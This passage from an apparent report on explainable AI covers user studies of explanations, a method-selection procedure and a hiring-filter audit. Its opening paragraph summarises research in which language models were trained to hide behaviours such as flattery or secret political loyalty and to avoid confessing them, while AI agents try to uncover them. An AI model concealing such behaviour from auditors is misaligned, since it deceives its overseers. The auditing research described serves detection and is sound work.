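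Increasingly, another AI does the searching when the model under study is a language model. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and to avoid confessing it. An AI agent investigated each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs when the agent could only chat with the model. This rose to 58.0% when a second model also wrote many varied openings for the investigated model to continue. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit, and altering the model's internal activity to make it more honest reduced success to 22.3%. Some tools produced relevant evidence that the agent failed to use, so a more capable agent might benefit more from them.

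Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, studied behaviours that nobody had planted. They asked an AI agent to predict whether an edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Neither sparse autoencoders, natural language autoencoders nor a third tool that answers questions about internal activity improved its predictions. The tools usually described both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. Natural language autoencoders explicitly stated the causal link in only 0.6% of the cases where there was one. Developers can run an edited prompt instead of predicting its effect, but the result leaves open whether these tools help people think of edits worth trying.

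### What a wrong lead costs

Karvonen and colleagues also show that such a test can be cheap. Gemma-3-27B, a Google language model, usually said that a short program produced random whole numbers from 2 to 9, when the range was 2 to 11. The program had two settings named "max" and "min", but "max" set how many different numbers were possible, not the highest one. An investigating agent suspected that the names caused the error and changed them to "a" and "b". The error then appeared in 1 of 30 responses, down from 26 of 30. A full investigation of 5 to 15 experiments costs about one or two dollars, so testing a wrong guess wastes perhaps 20 cents.

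An explanation that misses a fault does far more harm than one that raises a false alarm, because developers don't test for faults they don't suspect. If heatmaps point to ten possible faults and two are real, the developer wastes eight tests. But if the network also relies on a blurred background and the heatmaps miss it, the developer may release a faulty model. The methods Adebayo and colleagues tested struggled to detect this kind of reliance even when people knew about it. Developers should therefore look for faults in other ways too, such as examining the model's errors and testing it on data from elsewhere.

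A misleading explanation can also do harm when people act on it without testing it. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes experiments with 1,150 participants who tried to predict a classifier's decisions. Those who saw uninformative heatmaps did worse than those who saw none. A developer who removes a watermark because a heatmap highlights it, without checking whether the network used it, may likewise believe she has fixed a problem that is still there.

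Scientists face this risk more often, because testing a claim about the world can take years. If researchers drop a trial criterion because its Shapley value is near zero, the next trial may be the first test of that decision, and its patients bear the risk. Recalculating the hazard ratio with and without the criterion takes one more run of the program and could catch a mistake before anyone enrols.

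## Matching a method to a reader and a purpose

People often pick an explanation method because it is easy to use. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 people who had used post-hoc methods, most of them academics. Respondents could give several reasons for choosing their method, and 52.9% cited ease of use or good documentation, 47.1% popularity, and 29.4% rigorous research and testing. Eight of the 34 (23.5%) hadn't tested whether their explanations were correct, and five of those eight assumed the explanations were correct because they matched expectations. The most common check, which 44.1% used, was to compare the explanations with expert knowledge, but that measures plausibility rather than faithfulness to the model.

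Nine other respondents used only readable models. Six of them cited rigorous research, and seven said the method had helped significantly, compared with 15 of the 34. These groups are too small to show much, and people who liked their methods may have been more likely to respond.

Research papers rarely test whether explanations help anyone. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to classify 617 papers and found that 11% included a study with users, while 56% claimed to evaluate faithfulness. They checked 25 of the language model's answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them, so both figures are rough.

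### What readers do with explanations

Even experienced readers can trust an explanation too much. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave 11 data scientists a model that predicts income from census data, and set up six common problems for them to notice. Some saw the curves of an additive model and others saw SHAP plots for boosted trees. On average they noticed 2.5 of the problems, yet they rated their understanding of the plots at 5.6 out of 7. For one problem, the researchers had changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, which produced a spike in predicted income at that age. Only four of the 11 noticed anything odd, and one participant saw the spike and decided that it "makes sense".

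In a larger survey of 197 people, those shown the additive model's plots read them more accurately than those shown SHAP plots did. Some participants saw plots with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. They had less confidence in the model than the others did but were about as willing to deploy it.

A readable model doesn't guarantee that people will catch its mistakes either. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues asked about 1,000 people to price New York apartments with help from a linear model. Everyone saw the same predictions, but only some saw the model's coefficients. Before seeing each prediction, participants guessed what it would be. The table shows how far off their guesses were on average.

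| Model presented with | Coefficients shown | Coefficients hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Two features | $132,000 | $206,000 |
| Eight features | $261,000 | $239,000 |

Seeing the coefficients helped people predict the small model's prices but not the larger one's. People then saw an apartment with three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The model added $350,000 per bathroom, so its price was much too high. People who could see the coefficients corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't, possibly because the extra detail distracted them. Later experiments included two safeguards that are easy to add. The difference disappeared in one experiment when a message flagged unusual apartments, and it didn't appear in another where people gave their own estimate first.

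Explanations can also make people agree with bad advice. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), people judging beer reviews were right 82% of the time on their own and 89% of the time when they saw an AI's recommendation and its confidence. When the AI also highlighted words to explain its recommendation, they were right 88% of the time. On these reviews and on law-school admission questions, explaining the recommended answer improved accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. Better explanations may not fix this, since experts wrote the ones for the law questions. On book reviews, though, explanations helped people reject wrong recommendations, perhaps because most of the AI's mistakes there were easy to spot.

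*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that written explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%, without measurably reducing how often they overrode wrong advice. The paper warns that this benefit doesn't show that explanations help people tell good advice from bad.

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined experiments from 27 articles. Adding an explanation to AI advice improved people's accuracy by 0.09 standard deviations on average. If accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, that is about one percentage point. The effect was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias and 0.05 in those with a low risk. Without the high-risk studies, the average was 0.07 and no longer statistically significant. The effect was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for similar cases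 and −0.02 for counterfactuals, but these differences could easily be due to chance.

These averages measure only how accurately people classify cases, not whether an explanation helps an applicant correct her file or a developer find a bug. But they are a good reason not to count on explanations to help staff catch a model's mistakes. Explaining the model's general logic in advance may work better. In *Knowing (Not) to Know*, domain experts who received such an explanation judged their own ability more accurately and made better decisions about which tasks to delegate to the AI.

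Readers also don't reliably notice when an explanation is unfaithful. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), Baer, Zhang and colleagues asked 200 people to predict a simulated AI's decisions from highlighted parts of a graph. The highlights overlapped by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% with the part that determined the decision. People predicted less accurately at 70% and 55% than at 100%, while the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. So a serious loss of faithfulness harms understanding, but a small improvement in a faithfulness score may not help the reader. People's ratings of their own understanding matched their performance only when the highlights were fully correct. This is a reason to discount results like those of *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), where text written by a language model raised self-reported understanding and trust.

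### A procedure for choosing

Anyone choosing a method can work through these steps in order:

1. Write down the question and the decision that depends on it. Nobody can test "explain the model", but anyone with access can test "would a higher income have got her the loan?"
2. Name the reader. Note what she already knows, how much time she has, and whether she can query the model.
3. Note the type of data and the access to the model. Some methods need the model's weights and others only its outputs.
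4. Estimate the cost of a wrong explanation, both when it raises a false alarm and when it misses something.
5. If the choice of model is still open, train a readable one and compare its accuracy on new cases. Use it unless the loss of accuracy matters more than being able to read it.
6. If the model is a black box or already in use, answer the question by changing the input and running the model again.
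7. If nobody knows what to change, use an attribution to suggest possibilities. Then test them as thoroughly as the cost in step 4 requires.
8. Write next to the explanation what the reader may not conclude from it.

Step 5 is worth the effort even if the black box wins. According to *InstaSHAP* (2025), people can generally trust SHAP on a dataset if an additive model matches the black box's accuracy or reproduces its predictions, and should be wary if it can't do either. Reproducing the predictions is the stronger test, because two models that are each right about 90% of people can still disagree about 20% of them.

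Additive models also need care. In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020) found that different training programs can produce equally accurate models with contradictory curves. Models that used only a few features could miss patterns in the data and treat rare groups unfairly. Chang and colleagues favour tree-based additive models, such as EBMs.

The table applies the procedure to seven readers. A case officer decides individual cases, such as benefit claims, with the help of a model's recommendation. A validator checks a model for the organisation that uses it.

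| Reader | Question | First method to try | Required test | Forbidden inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant | What could I correct or change to be approved? | A scorecard with her points, or else a counterfactual alongside any reasons the law requires | Run the changed application, and check that it describes a possible person | The same change will work after the bank updates its model |
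| Case officer | Should I override this recommendation? | The model's error rate on similar cases, with a readable model's contributions if there is one | A trial that includes wrong recommendations and compares officers with and without the explanation | A sensible reason means that the recommendation is right |
| Clinician | Does this finding hold for my patient? | A patch map or named concepts for scans, a scorecard for records | The same kind of trial, plus edits to the scan or record | The model saw in the highlighted area what a doctor would see |
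| Model validator | Does the model have a fault that should stop us using it? | Direct queries and error rates for each group | Enough realistic queries to detect the smallest effect that matters | A feature with a low attribution has no effect |
| Developer | What is causing this error? | An attribution or a look at similar errors, to get leads | Change the suspected cause and run the model again | No leads means no fault |
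| Scientist | What causes this outcome? | Several equally accurate readable models, to suggest hypotheses | An experiment or a causal design | Whatever the model relies on causes the outcome |
| Language-model user | Can I rely on this answer? | Claims linked to sources, or code she can run | Check the sources or run the code on new inputs | The written reasoning includes everything that influenced the answer |

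### How published frameworks differ

*A Multi-Criteria Decision-Making Approach for the Selection of Explainable AI Methods* (2025) first keeps the methods that meet set requirements, then ranks them on weighted criteria using ten ranking techniques. LIME ranked first in 98.5% of sensitivity tests in one example, and Tree SHAP ranked first in 94.3% in the other. The rankings are therefore stable, but a method that consistently ranks first may still be unable to answer the reader's question.

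Weighted criteria also allow speed and simplicity to make up for unfaithfulness. With equal weights, a method that scores 0.3 for faithfulness, 0.9 for speed and 0.9 for simplicity averages 0.70, which beats the 0.67 average of a method that scores 0.9, 0.5 and 0.6. It seems safer to require a method to be faithful enough for the question before comparing anything else.

The same paper describes two tools that automate the choice. eXplego recommends one of 13 methods for tabular data after the user answers two to five questions. AutoXAI tunes and compares methods but covers only three. Tools like these could quickly produce a shortlist for step 7.

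Krutský, Němeček and colleagues (2025), in *XAI Desiderata for Trustworthy AI*, start from the application and the reader, as the procedure above does. Their chart leads from these to six desirable properties: faithfulness, robustness, intuitiveness, verifiability, actionability and scalability. They consider technical constraints last, so that a company can still change its model to suit the explanation it wants. That is sensible for a new system, but a company that bought its system could settle on a method that needs weights it doesn't have. Their "verifiability" includes experts being able to compare an explanation with what they already know. This helps experts notice strange behaviour, but it can favour plausible explanations over faithful ones.

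*Proposed Guidelines for the Responsible Use of Explainable Machine Learning* (2019) recommends using explanations to understand a model and testing to decide whether to trust it. In its example, Shapley values and an analysis of errors showed that a credit-card model relied too heavily on customers' most recent repayment status, which was a reason to trust it less. The guidelines reserve readable models for life- or mission-critical uses, whereas step 5 recommends trying one whenever the choice of model is still open, which usually takes little effort, at least for tabular data.

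### A hiring filter

A company wants to buy a filter that recommends which applicants to interview for customer-support jobs. The filter reads each CV and cover letter, along with three numbers: years of experience, a test score, and months since the applicant's last job. The head of recruitment asks for it to be "explainable".

That request could mean several things. Recruiters will want to know when to overrule the filter, and rejected applicants will want to know what they can correct. But the company should start with its validator, who has to check the filter for faults serious enough to stop the purchase, because such a fault could affect thousands of applicants. She has heard that filters penalise career gaps, so she asks whether a gap of a year or more lowers the chance of an interview for otherwise identical applicants.

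She can run the filter as often as she likes, but the vendor won't share its weights, so she can't use gradients or probes. She should accept some false alarms, because each would waste only an afternoon, while a missed fault could deny hundreds of people an interview.

For step 5, two colleagues score 2,000 past applications on six items, such as customer-service experience and clear writing. An EBM combines these scores with the three numbers. On new cases, the EBM matches the interviewers' verdicts 74% of the time, compared with 81% for the filter. The company decides that 140 more mismatches per 2,000 applicants is too many. The comparison is imperfect, though, because it covers only people who got an interview, and the interviewers may themselves have marked people down for gaps.

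The validator then queries the model directly. She takes 400 real applications with a gap of at least a year and runs several versions of each.

| Version | Recommended out of 400 |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 80 |
| Gap removed from the number only | 84 |
| Gap removed from the text only | 86 |
| Gap removed from both | 120 |
| Unrelated passage of similar length removed from the text | 81 |

Removing the gap everywhere increases recommendations by half. Of the 400 applicants, 46 gain a recommendation and six lose one, a split far too uneven to be chance. Removing the gap from only the number or only the text changes little, apparently because the filter lowers the score if it finds a gap in either. Those two versions are also inconsistent, since the number and the text disagree. If she had changed only one thing at a time, she would have concluded that gaps hardly matter.

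The table also shows that deleting the number would probably not fix the filter, because the text would still reveal the gap. It doesn't show whether people with gaps do the job worse. To find that out, the company would need to hire some of them and see how they perform.

So far she has tested only a fault she already suspected. To look for others, she runs LIME several times on a sample of rejected applications and notes the words that consistently rank near the top. One is "part-time". She replaces it with "full-time" in 300 applications that contain it, whether or not the filter recommended them. Eight gain a recommendation and five lose one, which could easily be chance, so she moves on to the next word.

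In her report, she recommends that the company not use the filter until the vendor fixes the penalty for gaps. She adds that the company cannot conclude that the filter is otherwise fair, or that these results will apply to the next version. When the vendor sends a new version, she repeats the test on different applications, in case the vendor has tuned the filter to the original 400.

If the company adopts the fixed filter, a good starting point is for recruiters to read an application and form a view before they see the recommendation. The company can then show them how often the filter is right about similar applicants, and flag unusual applications. It should highlight the words that counted for and against an applicant only if a trial shows that this helps recruiters catch wrong recommendations. In *When Should Humans Override AI?*, Gallaga describes an experiment in which people were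 4.5 percentage points more likely to override an AI when its explanations highlighted gender rather than task-relevant information, but those overrides were no more accurate than the others.

Rejected applicants need a different kind of explanation. For people affected by a CV filter, the chart by Krutský and colleagues prioritises explanations they can act on, which suggests a counterfactual. With the original filter, one applicant's counterfactual might be that she would have got an interview if her application hadn't revealed the two years she spent caring for her mother. This is true and she could act on it, but it amounts to advice to hide the gap, even though the filter is what needs to change. The company would do better to send her the three numbers it used so that she can check them. If it recorded her test score as 48 instead of 84, it can correct the score, run the filter again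 and tell her whether she now gets an interview.
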